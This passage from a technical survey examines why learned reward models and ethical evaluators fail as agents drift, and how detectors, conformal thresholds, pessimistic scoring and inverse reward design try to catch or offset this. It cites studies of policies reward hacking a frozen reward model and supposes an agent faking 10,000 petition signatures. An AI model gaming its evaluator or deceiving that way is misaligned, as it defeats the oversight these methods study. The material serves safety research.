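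The disadvantage is that a few heavily weighted comparisons can decide the result, so noise in their labels matters more. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted reward model's loss on the new policy's outputs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

4W ℜ + W C √( (2/N) ln(2/δ) )

W is the largest weight, N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and ℜ measures how easily the reward model could fit random noise. Both terms grow in proportion to W. If W doubles, a developer needs four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

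Weighting also can't make up for missing data. If the original robot never drove faster than 1 metre per second, there are no fast drives to weight. A more flexible reward model could represent the right curve, but it couldn't learn from slow drives alone where the curve turns. The formula requires π₁ to give some probability to everything that π₂ might do. Ackermann and colleagues point out that ordinary language models meet this condition, because they give every possible text a probability above zero. In practice this may not help much. Their training set contained about 278,000 pairs, so a type of response that π₁ writes once in a billion attempts would almost certainly be missing from it. The same kind of gap makes the coverage ratio infinite for a covered baby.

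The clearest test of the method is a toy problem in which each action is two numbers and the reward model is a tiny network. With standard training, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model with exact importance weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to optimal in three rounds.

The method also improved language models that summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model used in place of human judges. The share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6% for one small model, averaged over three runs, and from 80.5% to 89.6% for another. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about 3 points for the better of two models.

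However, importance weighting seems to explain only a modest part of these gains. At each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also changed the reference point for the KL penalty from the original policy to the latest one, which let the policy move further. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method raised it to 71.7%.

The weights were also nearly equal. Exact weights become enormous for long texts. For example, if each of the 200 tokens in a pair is 10% more likely under the new policy, the weight is about 190 million. To reduce the noise, Ackermann and colleagues limited the weights and raised them to the power of 0.001. Under their formula, no pair could count more than about 0.2% extra, and a pair with an exact weight of 10⁻⁵⁰ would still keep about 89% of its influence. Stronger weighting also beat standard training, but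 it did not beat the nearly equal weights. The toy problem is therefore better evidence for the theory than the language-model results.

### Measurements during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a frozen judge on a policy's outputs throughout training. Their judge, based on a language model with about 27 billion parameters, estimates the probability that a mathematics answer is correct. They calibrated it on about 1,000 answers from four other models, froze it, and trained the policy, a much smaller model, against it for 100 steps. They checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against an answer key that played no part in the training.

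The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the small model had learned to inflate it. The judge's calibration error was 7.4 points, compared with 14.1 for a judge that used the same underlying model in the usual way. The small model improved about as much as one trained with the answer key.

The judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor used only problems that the small model usually failed. It gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 89% of the time, down from 96%. Harder problems therefore hurt the judge's performance more than 100 steps of training had, and they made it overconfident when it had been slightly cautious before.

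This is encouraging evidence about modest drift, but 100 steps is a short run, and the small model's accuracy on a standard test rose only from 72.2% to 76.8%. Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for the company that built the judge. They note that DeepSeek-V4's developers use the policy itself as the judge, so the judge changes whenever the policy does, and don't report whether its scores are calibrated.

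The results are less reassuring in creative writing, which has no answer key. *EvoRS* (2026) reports that signs of reward hacking became more common during training, both with a fixed scoring rubric and with an existing method for updating rubrics.

An evaluator that scores higher on a fixed benchmark may not train a better policy. *EvoLM* (2026) compares an evaluator that was trained first and then frozen with one that was updated alongside the policy. The frozen evaluator was more accurate on a standard benchmark, but its policy averaged 68.3% on later tests, compared with 69.3% for the policy trained with the updated evaluator. That difference is small, but *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) also supports updating the evaluator as the policy changes. It found that training an evaluator on the current policy's responses helped, while more training on the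 old policy's responses could make it worse.

These language-model studies track training steps, signs of hacking or final performance. None reports how a reward model's accuracy falls as the policy moves further from its starting point, which a developer would need to know to decide when to stop trusting a frozen reward model.

### From helpfulness and mathematics to ethics

The argument about misspecification applies to any learned evaluator. Human moral preferences are probably at least as hard to represent exactly as preferences between summaries, so an ethical reward model should have the same problem when the policy changes. The accuracy figures are much less likely to apply to ethical reward models.

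Lin and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark with separate sections for chat, reasoning and safety. The small explicit model trained on Chatbot Arena was right in 89.6% of easy chat comparisons but only 37.7% of safety comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Training on UltraFeedback gave 52.4% on safety, and training on HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") gave 74.1%. Perhaps people on Chatbot Arena tended to prefer an answer to a refusal, even when a refusal was safer.

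Another advantage of mathematics is that researchers can use an answer key to detect a judge's overconfidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating their judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. An ethical evaluator would need labels that people may not agree on. People can disagree even with a game's official score. Ibarz and colleagues found that reward models trained on human comparisons failed in Montezuma's Revenge partly because people penalised the character's death and the game did not.

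The Bradley–Terry formula also handles disagreement poorly. In the earlier crying-baby case, where 60% of people would comfort the baby even if that wakes another, the fitted lead for comforting is about 0.4. The lead would be the same if everyone had the same weak preference and chose comforting 60% of the time, so the score does not show whether 40% of people objected. In both cases, an agent that simply maximises the score will comfort the baby every time.

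Finally, comparisons show only which option is better, so adding 100 to every score the reward model gives would not change the preferences it predicts. Suppose an exploring robot reaches a room where every route it tries hurts someone, and annotators compare clips of those routes. The reward model can learn which injury people mind least, but it can't learn from these comparisons that the robot should have stayed out of the room.

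## Detecting states the evaluator cannot judge

An evaluator returns the same kind of score for a baby under a blanket as for a baby in the open, with nothing to mark a state as unfamiliar. Some designers therefore add a detector, a separate calculation that takes the state, or something derived from it, and returns a number that should be higher for unfamiliar states. The detector raises an alarm if the number passes a threshold.

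Every detector needs reference examples of what is normal. A detector meant to show where an evaluator lacks data should use the evaluator's own training examples. Most studies use other examples, usually episodes recorded from the agent, so their detectors measure what is new to the agent rather than to the evaluator.

### Distance from the training data

A neural evaluator turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and computes the score from them. Designers can record the features of all the reference examples, calculate their mean μ and covariance Σ, and measure how far the features h(x) of a new input lie from the mean. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

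D(x) = √[ (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ) ]

Σ⁻¹ rescales each difference by how much the reference examples vary in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a difference of 5 in the first is half a standard deviation, while a difference of 1 in the second is ten standard deviations. D is then about 10, and nearly all of it comes from the second feature.

If the features follow a bell curve, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a natural threshold. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used this threshold to monitor language models as they trained against a reward model. They flagged a response if fewer than 1% of normal responses would lie that far out. The share of flagged responses was low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4, prompted with a list of symptoms such as excessive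 caution and repetitive text, separately classed many of the outlying responses as reward hacking.

Those failures appeared after long training against the reward model, so they don't show that the distance would detect an error on a state the agent had just reached. The reference examples were also responses from the initial language model, not the reward model's training comparisons. A large distance therefore shows that the policy has moved, but not necessarily that the reward model has no data on its new responses.

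A bigger limitation is that the method worked only with a reward model that Miao and colleagues had trained to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. In the features of a standard reward model, outliers were scattered and did not reliably mark bad responses, so a designer can't add this detector to an existing evaluator and expect the same result.

Discarding information can make an unfamiliar state look familiar. If no label in the training data depended on what was under a blanket, the features may not record it. A blanket with a baby under it could then have the same features, and so the same distance, as an empty one. The formula also assumes that normal examples form a single cluster. If half the reference images show a bright nursery and half a dark one, a state halfway between them may be closest to the mean even though it resembles neither.

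### Disagreement between evaluators

An ensemble is several models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. Each of the K members scores the same input, and the detector returns the standard deviation of their scores:

σ(x) = √[ (1/(K − 1)) Σᵢ (rᵢ(x) − r̄(x))² ]

Here rᵢ is the score from member i and r̄ is the average score. Training pushes the members to agree on familiar cases but not on unfamiliar ones. Suppose five moral classifiers score a move across open floor between 0.88 and 0.92, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If they score the route over the blanket 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.37.

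However, the ensemble members may also agree on unfamiliar cases. If they all drift towards the same average answer, as Kang and colleagues' models often did, σ will be close to zero where the designer most needs a warning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that members of reward-model ensembles can fail in the same ways.

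Small ensembles also give noisy estimates of variance. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error of the estimated variance at √(2/(K − 1)) for an ensemble of K members, which is 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members, but reward-model ensembles typically have between three and ten.

### Errors in reconstruction and prediction

Another family of detectors uses a model's error as the novelty score. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Its score is the squared difference between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂:

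‖ x − x̂ ‖²

An autoencoder trained only on normal examples should rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. But Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that a powerful autoencoder may rebuild some novel inputs just as well. The error in random network distillation can also help detect unfamiliar inputs if the predictor trains on reference data and then stays fixed.

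Other detectors use the error of a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, as in prediction-error curiosity:

‖ s′ − f(s, a) ‖²

A large error between the model's prediction and what actually happens can reveal a broken motor or a slippery floor. According to Mittag and colleagues, a large error is ambiguous, because some normal transitions are hard to predict. For an ethical evaluator, small errors are the more serious problem. If the robot drives over a blanket and moves one square forward, as the model predicted, the error is too small to raise an alarm.

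A dynamics model also has to learn from records of states, actions and next states. The written scenarios used to train the moral classifier for text adventures contain no such records, so a designer could train this detector only on the agent's own experience. After the agent had made 10,000 trips over the blanket, the detector would treat the route as normal.

### Conformal thresholds and intervals

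Someone still has to choose the threshold for an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way of doing this with a guarantee. The designer sets aside n normal examples for calibration, computes the detector's score for each, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where α is the false-alarm rate the designer will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest. A new normal case is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the combined scores, so it exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time. The proof works for any detector, even a useless one, because it limits false alarms on familiar cases and promises nothing about catching unfamiliar ones.

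It does require *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case must be equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. An exploring agent violates it because its current policy is not the one that produced the calibration cases and each state depends on the one before. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) add in *GalilAI* that an agent can miss a change in its environment if its policy never leads it to the part that changed.

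Choosing among options can make uncertainty estimates unreliable even when every option is familiar. Suppose a conformal method gives each of ten routes an interval that contains its true moral score 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one interval misses the true score. An agent that picks the route with the best-looking interval is more likely to pick one that the evaluator overrates, so the 90% figure no longer applies to its choice.

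Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, tried to guarantee detection instead. They trained five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and set the threshold so that only a fraction δ of the errors on normal transitions fell below it. They flagged a transition as novel when all five errors were above the threshold. If novel transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, a single network misses at most a fraction δ of the novel ones.

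Guaranteeing a high detection rate requires a very low threshold. With δ = 5%, 95% of a single network's errors on normal transitions are also above it. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms. Partly to reduce them, they use five networks and raise an alarm only when all five errors are above the threshold. But if the networks' errors were independent, about 77% of normal transitions would still raise an alarm. This rule also weakens the guarantee, since a novel transition goes undetected if any one network reconstructs it well. In the worst case, the guaranteed detection rate falls to 75%.

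Their experiments used the AUC to measure how well the errors ranked novel transitions above normal ones, which doesn't depend on the threshold. On four simulated control tasks, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. For rarely visited states alone, the average was 0.84, hardly better than the 0.83 of an older method based on uncertainty about future reward. The rare states in this test also had unpredictable outcomes, while the common ones had predictable outcomes, so a detector could do well by responding to the randomness and not to the lack of data.

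*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the reward model. The model predicts a set of quantiles, such as the value that the true rating has a 10% chance of falling below. Calibration then determines how many neighbouring quantiles to join into an interval that covers the true rating 90% of the time. A wide interval suggests that the score is unreliable.

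To test the uncertainty estimates, researchers ranked held-out examples by uncertainty, kept the more certain half and measured the squared error of the predictions for that half. One dataset contained ratings of how severe the harm in a response was, and predicting those ratings is fairly close to an ethical evaluator's task.

| How the half was chosen | Squared error, severity of harm | Squared error, helpfulness |
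|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.173 | 0.611 |
| Lowest ensemble disagreement | 0.110 | 0.433 |
| Narrowest conformal interval | 0.013 | 0.387 |

Each method used its own predictions, so some of the improvement may come from more accurate scores rather than a better choice of cases. But the results suggest that reward models can learn which ordinary cases they judge well.

These results are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, because the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples and no policy was trained against the reward model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training could make the intervals less reliable. The network learns to predict the width of an interval from how much ratings varied in the training data, so the interval need not widen for a response unlike any in that data.

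Two of the older methods in the comparison were designed for changing data. *Weighted conformal prediction* gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but the weights depend on the same ratio of probabilities that becomes infinite for a covered baby. *Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts its intervals according to whether the latest one contained the true answer. This suits weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day, but a robot whose moral mistakes go unreviewed never receives the answers the method needs.

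### Scores that rise in normal episodes

Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a humanoid walk. They trained ten policies for each task, froze them, and introduced faults a third of the way through an episode. The faults in the main comparison were noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in all the readings and a stuck motor.

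Mittag and colleagues found that detector scores tend to rise during an episode even without a fault. Learned models often make larger errors later in an episode, for example when a lander is about to touch the ground. A researcher who compares scores before and after a fault may therefore conclude that the detector responded to the fault when its scores rose only because time had passed. To check for this, they labelled the last two-thirds of fault-free episodes as faulty, and eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect the nonexistent fault.

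Their remedy is to compare each score with the score at the same step of a matching episode without the fault. In an earlier study by the same group, this comparison lowered one detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

With this correction, the main designs performed as follows. The false-alarm figures apply when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay figures apply at a higher threshold, where about 5% of normal steps raise an alarm.

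| Detector | False alarms | Steps before the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 39% | 53 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 35% | 27 |
| Autoencoder error | 33% | 31 |
| Dynamics-prediction error | 24% | 12 |
| Best of the 15 | 13% | 11 |

The best detector combines forward and backward predictions of each transition, compares the result with what is normal for that step, and averages it over 20 steps. A simpler version that uses only forward predictions did about as well. The milk robot's entire trip takes 18 steps, so even a detection delay of 11 steps would leave little time to prevent harm.

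These detectors used the agent's observations rather than a moral evaluator's features or scores, so their ranking may not hold for detectors that use an evaluator. The drift would probably still occur, at least in detectors that rely on learned models. An agent that learns to survive longer will spend more time in the late stages of an episode, where false alarms are more common. Comparing each step with the normal profile for that step helps only while the policy stays the same. If training changes the route so that the robot is in a different room at step 300, the old profile for that step is out of date.

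### How many alarms are right

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common novel states are. Take a detector that catches 95% of novel states and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones, which is better than any of the 15 detectors managed. Out of 10,000 states:

| | 1% of states are novel | 40% of states are novel |
|---|---|---|
| Novel states caught | 95 | 3,800 |
| Novel states missed | 5 | 200 |
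| False alarms | 495 | 300 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16% | 93% |

When an agent mostly stays in familiar states, the detector's alarms are usually wrong. When the agent explores heavily, the alarms are usually right, but the detector misses 40 times as many unfamiliar states, or 2% of all the states the agent visits. With the 13% false-alarm rate of the best detector in the benchmark, 7% of alarms would be right for the cautious agent and 83% for the exploratory one.

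A detector this good would still help a lot. In the earlier example with 40% unfamiliar states, the evaluator misjudged 13.2% of all states. With the detector, it would misjudge about 1.7% of all states without an alarm, but the designers would have to deal with alarms on 41% of states.

This calculation assumes that the evaluator is no more likely to be wrong about the states the detector misses than about those it catches. Training can make that assumption false. A detector that misses the blanket once will normally miss it on every visit, so if the evaluator also overrates that route, the agent learns to return to it and the share of missed states grows.

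### Detection and safety

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, asked whether detecting unfamiliar situations makes a reinforcement-learning system safer. They compared several detectors and found it difficult to separate harmless novelty from potentially dangerous novelty. They also found that standard tests can be misleading, depending on how researchers define "unknown".

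A drone might meet a stronger gust of wind than any in its training but fly through it without difficulty. An alarm would be a correct detection if "unknown" means any change from training, but a mistake if it means a change the drone can't handle. A detector could therefore get an excellent score under the broad definition while mostly interrupting flights that were going well. Haider and colleagues point out that an unknown situation doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful decision. An agent can also behave dangerously in a situation it has met many times.

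Their system also needs a fallback policy that takes over after an alarm. In some applications the policy can simply be to do nothing, but that would be a poor choice for Dargasz's delivery robot if the alarm went off because someone was in the river.

Haider and colleagues studied agents that had finished training and did not address how an agent can explore safely. Novelty is routine and often desirable during exploration, so an alarm that can't distinguish a harmless new room from a dangerous one would interrupt the agent constantly.

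### Unusual inputs and new moral situations

An ethical evaluator can also face a new moral situation without receiving an unusual input. Suppose an agent with internet access signs a petition 10,000 times under invented names. Each entry in its log reads "I signed the petition", a sentence that is common in language models' training data. The people who labelled the evaluator's examples may never have considered such a campaign.

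Suppose someone in a dragon costume drops a glove and a robot hands it back. The camera images may be unlike anything in the training data, but the moral question is very ordinary.

An alarm about the dragon may still be useful, because unusual scenery could cause an evaluator to err, much as a change in point of view did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests. The petition is more worrying, because a detector that checks one entry at a time would not flag it.

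Looking at longer stretches of behaviour should help. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues found that the leading detectors of 2024 failed to identify anomalies correlated over time, and built one that extracts patterns from a series of observations. But context doesn't always solve the problem. In one of Mittag and colleagues' additional tests, the agent's observations arrived a few steps late, so each one looked plausible by itself. The detector with the best overall record had an AUC of only about 0.68 on the two tasks where they could run this test.

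Even a detector that flagged 10,000 signatures would only be responding to an unusual pattern, and many unusual patterns are innocent, such as a robot watering 10,000 plants. Telling which patterns are innocent takes moral judgement, which the evaluator was supposed to provide.

Miao and colleagues keep only the features relevant to people's preferences, which should make the detector less sensitive to dragon costumes. But those are the features that mattered to past labels, and a new moral situation may depend on something that never mattered before. None of these studies tested a detector on a moral classifier, so none measured how often unusual inputs and new moral situations coincide.

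### Missing data and contested values

Disagreement within an ensemble can also come from a difference in values, even when the situation is familiar. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) studies agents whose belief is divided among several ethical theories. A utilitarian theory, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce, may recommend lying to save a life, while a theory based on rules may forbid it. Philosophers have discussed this dilemma at length, and two evaluators, each trained on one of these theories, would still disagree about it after a million examples.

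The standard deviation is also hard to interpret for such an ensemble, because the theories may have no common scale. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 1,000 wouldn't change which actions it prefers but would greatly increase the measured disagreement. Ecoffet and Lehman propose that the theories vote, and one of their methods first divides each theory's scores by their typical spread. This keeps a theory from dominating just because its scores are large, but it doesn't show whether any of the evaluators has enough data.

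When all the members learn from the same group of people, there is a way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Let member i predict that a share pᵢ of people would find an act acceptable, and let p̄ be the average prediction. The total uncertainty about a randomly chosen person's verdict is then

p̄ (1 − p̄) = (1/K) Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) + (1/K) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The term with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is large when the members predict that people are divided. The term with (pᵢ − p̄)² is large when the members make different predictions about people, which suggests a lack of data. Two acts with the same average score can be quite different:

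| Predictions of five members | Average | Division among people | Disagreement among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.073 | 0.167 |

The top row could be the earlier crying-baby case, where the members have learned that people disagree. In the bottom row, the members were probably trained on too few similar cases.

This works only if the training labels record how divided people were. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard preference training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. If the designers labeled the crying-baby case "acceptable", all five members could learn to predict a share close to 1. Both terms would then be close to zero, and the contested act would look settled. Training on each person's vote, or on the share of votes, avoids this.

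The formula helps less when the ensemble members learned from different groups of people, because a gap between their predictions could come from too little training data or from disagreement between the groups. A designer could collect more labels from each group on the disputed kind of case, retrain, and see whether the gap shrinks.

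## Scoring unfamiliar states pessimistically

After a detector raises an alarm, someone still has to decide what the agent should do. Pessimistic scoring makes that decision automatically, by lowering the evaluator's score in proportion to its uncertainty:

pessimistic score = score − λ × uncertainty

The designer chooses λ. Suppose a robot can take a familiar route with a score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, or a novel route with a score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.5:

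| λ | Familiar route | Novel route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Novel |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.65 | Novel |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Familiar |

The robot's choice changes at λ = 2/3. The routes and the evaluator are the same in every row, so by setting λ the designer decides how large an apparent benefit must be before the robot acts on a score that may be wrong.

The uncertainty can come from an ensemble's disagreement or another of the estimates described earlier, and the penalty is only as reliable as that estimate. If an ensemble's members agree on a wrong score, the penalty leaves that score unchanged, whatever the value of λ.

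### Learning from a fixed record

Much of the work on pessimistic scoring comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of behaviour and can't try anything itself. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the main difficulty *extrapolation error*. The Q update uses an estimate of the next action's value, Q(s′, a′). The agent may pick a next action that isn't in the record, and the network still returns an estimate for it. These estimates can be too high or too low, but an agent that looks for the highest one repeatedly picks actions whose values are overestimated, and each update passes the errors back to earlier states.

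They demonstrated this with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. Two agents trained simultaneously on the same data, but only one controlled the robot that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial, and its estimates of future reward were unstable. When the agent in control overrates an action, it tries the action, sees the result and corrects its estimate. The other agent learns only from the recorded data, so it never gets this correction. Even an agent trained on a million steps by an expert soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, because it overrated them.

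An exploring agent with a fixed ethical evaluator can find out by trial whether a route leads to the milk, but no number of trips over the blanket will correct the classifier's score. For moral purposes, the agent is learning from a fixed record of human judgements, so methods for offline learning are relevant even though it is free to try anything.

### When pessimism provably works

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate the problem with an agent that makes a single choice between actions. The agent estimates each action's reward from N recorded tries, with a typical error of 1/√N. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and has 100 recorded tries, while ten others are worth 0 and have one each. With so little data on the ten, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of them has a higher estimate than the good action, so an agent that picks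 the highest estimate will almost always pick a worthless action.

Subtracting 2/√N from each estimate lowers the good action's estimate by 0.2 and each of the others by 2. The chance of a wrong choice then falls to about 10%.

Their general result has a short proof in this one-step case. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the estimate and Γ the penalty, and suppose that Γ is at least as large as the error for every action. If â is the action with the highest pessimistic score and a\* is the best action, then

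r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ r̂(a\*) − Γ(a\*) ≥ r(a\*) − 2Γ(a\*)

The first step holds because r̂(â) is too high by at most Γ(â), the second because the agent chose â, and the third because r̂(a\*) is too low by at most Γ(a\*). So the agent loses at most twice the penalty on the best action. In a longer task, the method works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty at each step. The total loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

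This bound depends on how well the data covers what a good agent would do, not on how much data there is about bad actions. For problems with a certain linear structure, Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

The conditions will be hard to meet for an ethical evaluator. The penalty must be at least as large as the error everywhere, and *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes finding a penalty that is both valid and small as the remaining problem. If the classifier gives the route over the blanket a score of 0.9 and the right score is 0, the penalty there must be at least 0.9, but a designer who has never considered that a baby might be under the blanket can't check that the penalty is large enough. A huge penalty on every action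 would be valid, but the bound would then allow a huge loss.

The recorded judgements also have to cover what the best policy would do. If none of them resembles pulling a person out of the water, the penalty on a rescue is large, and the robot could leave the person there without violating the bound.

### Pushing down the actions that look best

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to be pessimistic without estimating uncertainty. They train the critic to minimise the following quantity, averaged over the states in the record:

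α [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions ] + ½ (error in the Q update)²

The last term is the usual one. The first term is close to the highest estimate in the state, so training lowers the estimate for whichever action looks best. The second term raises the estimates for actions in the record. These two effects nearly cancel if the best-looking action is common in the record, but the lowering effect is stronger if that action is rare or absent. The constant α sets the strength of both effects.

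As a result, the method marks a policy down for departing from the record. With exact estimates, the reduction at each state is α times

Σₐ π(a | s) [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1 ]

where π₀(a | s) is the share of people in the record who took action a. Suppose 90% of them went around a blanket and 10% went over it. A policy that always goes around loses 0.11α, and one that always goes over it loses 9α.

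Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value in any recorded state. The guarantee covers the estimate averaged over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a particular action can still be too high.

The method did especially well on mixed records. With data from a simulated walking robot that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 91 on a scale where an expert scores about 100, while the best of five other methods scored 3. However, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that its performance falls as the share of random behaviour grows. The penalty favours whatever behaviour is common in the record, good or bad. If most people in a record of human conduct walked past a stranger in trouble, the critic would lower its score for stopping to help.

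For an exploring agent, there is a more serious gap. The guarantee covers unfamiliar actions in recorded states, and Kumar and colleagues point out that a policy may still meet unfamiliar states once it is in use. Training has applied neither push there, so the critic simply extrapolates. (A critic that predicts harm needs the opposite correction, because a cautious estimate of harm is a high one.)

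### Telling useful novelty from harmful novelty

A penalty on all unfamiliar actions also suppresses good ones. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to penalise only the harmful ones. To identify unfamiliar actions, they add noise to an action and use a model trained on the recorded data to remove it. If the restored action is far from the original, they treat the original as unfamiliar.

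A second model then predicts the state the unfamiliar action would lead to. The action counts as useful if that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the state the best familiar action would lead to. Training gives useful actions a bonus for the improvement and pushes the value of all other unfamiliar actions towards the minimum.

The gain over a uniform penalty was small. Averaged over nine simulated movement tasks, the full method scored 93.2, compared with 91.6 for a version that penalised all unfamiliar actions equally and 92.1 for one that did not penalise the useful actions but gave them no bonus.

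"Harmful" here means bad for the task. Driving over the blanket is an unfamiliar action that puts the robot on familiar floor, closer to the milk, so this rule would classify it as useful and add a bonus. The robot's next state does not include the harm to the baby. The method could work for ethics if the value of a state reflected the moral consequences of getting there, but a designer who could estimate such values reliably would have little need for the method.

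### Inverse reward design

The methods so far treat the recorded rewards as correct and deal with the gaps between them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) allows that the designer may have written the reward function with only certain situations in mind.

In their example, called Lavaland, an engineer named Alice programs a robot named Rob to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her reward function works well on training maps made of dirt and grass. Then Rob is sent somewhere with lava, which Alice never considered. Her function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive straight through the lava.

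Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she chose a function that leads to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. Write the reward for a path as w · φ, where φ counts the squares of each terrain along the path and w contains a weight for each terrain. Let φ̃ be the average counts for the paths Rob takes on the training maps when he follows Alice's function. The probability that her true weights are w is then proportional to

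P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of those weights before Rob sees Alice's reward function, and β is higher the better she is at designing rewards. Z(w) corrects for weights that would make any reward function look good on the training maps. Since those maps contain no lava, its count in φ̃ is zero and its weight has no effect on the formula. Rob therefore can't tell from Alice's function whether she hates lava, loves it or doesn't care.

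Rob still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose the weight for a square of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. One route takes 6 steps and crosses two squares of lava, and another takes 10 steps and avoids the lava.

| Weight for lava | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| +10 | 34 | 10 |
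| Average | 14 | 10 |
| Worst case | −6 | 10 |

If Rob maximises the average, he drives through the lava, just as he would if he were certain that its weight was 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample many possible weights and choose the path whose worst case is best:

maximise over paths: min over sampled w of w · φ(path)

In practice they took the minimum separately at each step, which was more robust because no single sample had to contain the worst weight for every terrain.

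They then measured how often robots touched lava on test maps where lava covered 5% of the squares. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava by planning for the worst case. Worst-case planning also helped in a test that imitated reward hacking. Two sensors had always agreed during training, but on some squares of the test maps, one sensor's reading matched the target and the other's matched grass. The robot that planned for the worst case went to a target where both readings matched.

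In a more realistic version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and no terrain labels. When Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers, the cautious robot did about as well as before. But when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier had no category for lava, so it had a good chance of labeling at least one lava square as the target. The planning that the robot used to work out what Alice wanted also relied on these labels.

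A robot with a moral classifier is in this harder position. Once the classifier has labelled a baby under a blanket as a harmless blanket, uncertainty about how strongly people object to hurting babies makes no difference. The robot has to be pessimistic earlier, while its data still distinguishes a blanket with a baby under it from one with nothing under it.

### The need for a reference point

A weakness of worst-case planning is that its result can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point, which doesn't affect ordinary planning. Adding the same number to every option's score under one set of weights doesn't change which option scores highest under those weights, but it can change which option has the best worst case. Suppose a designer shifts the scores so that one option scores zero under every set of weights. Any other option then has a worst case below zero unless it scores at least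 zero under every sampled set. The option fixed at zero therefore usually wins.

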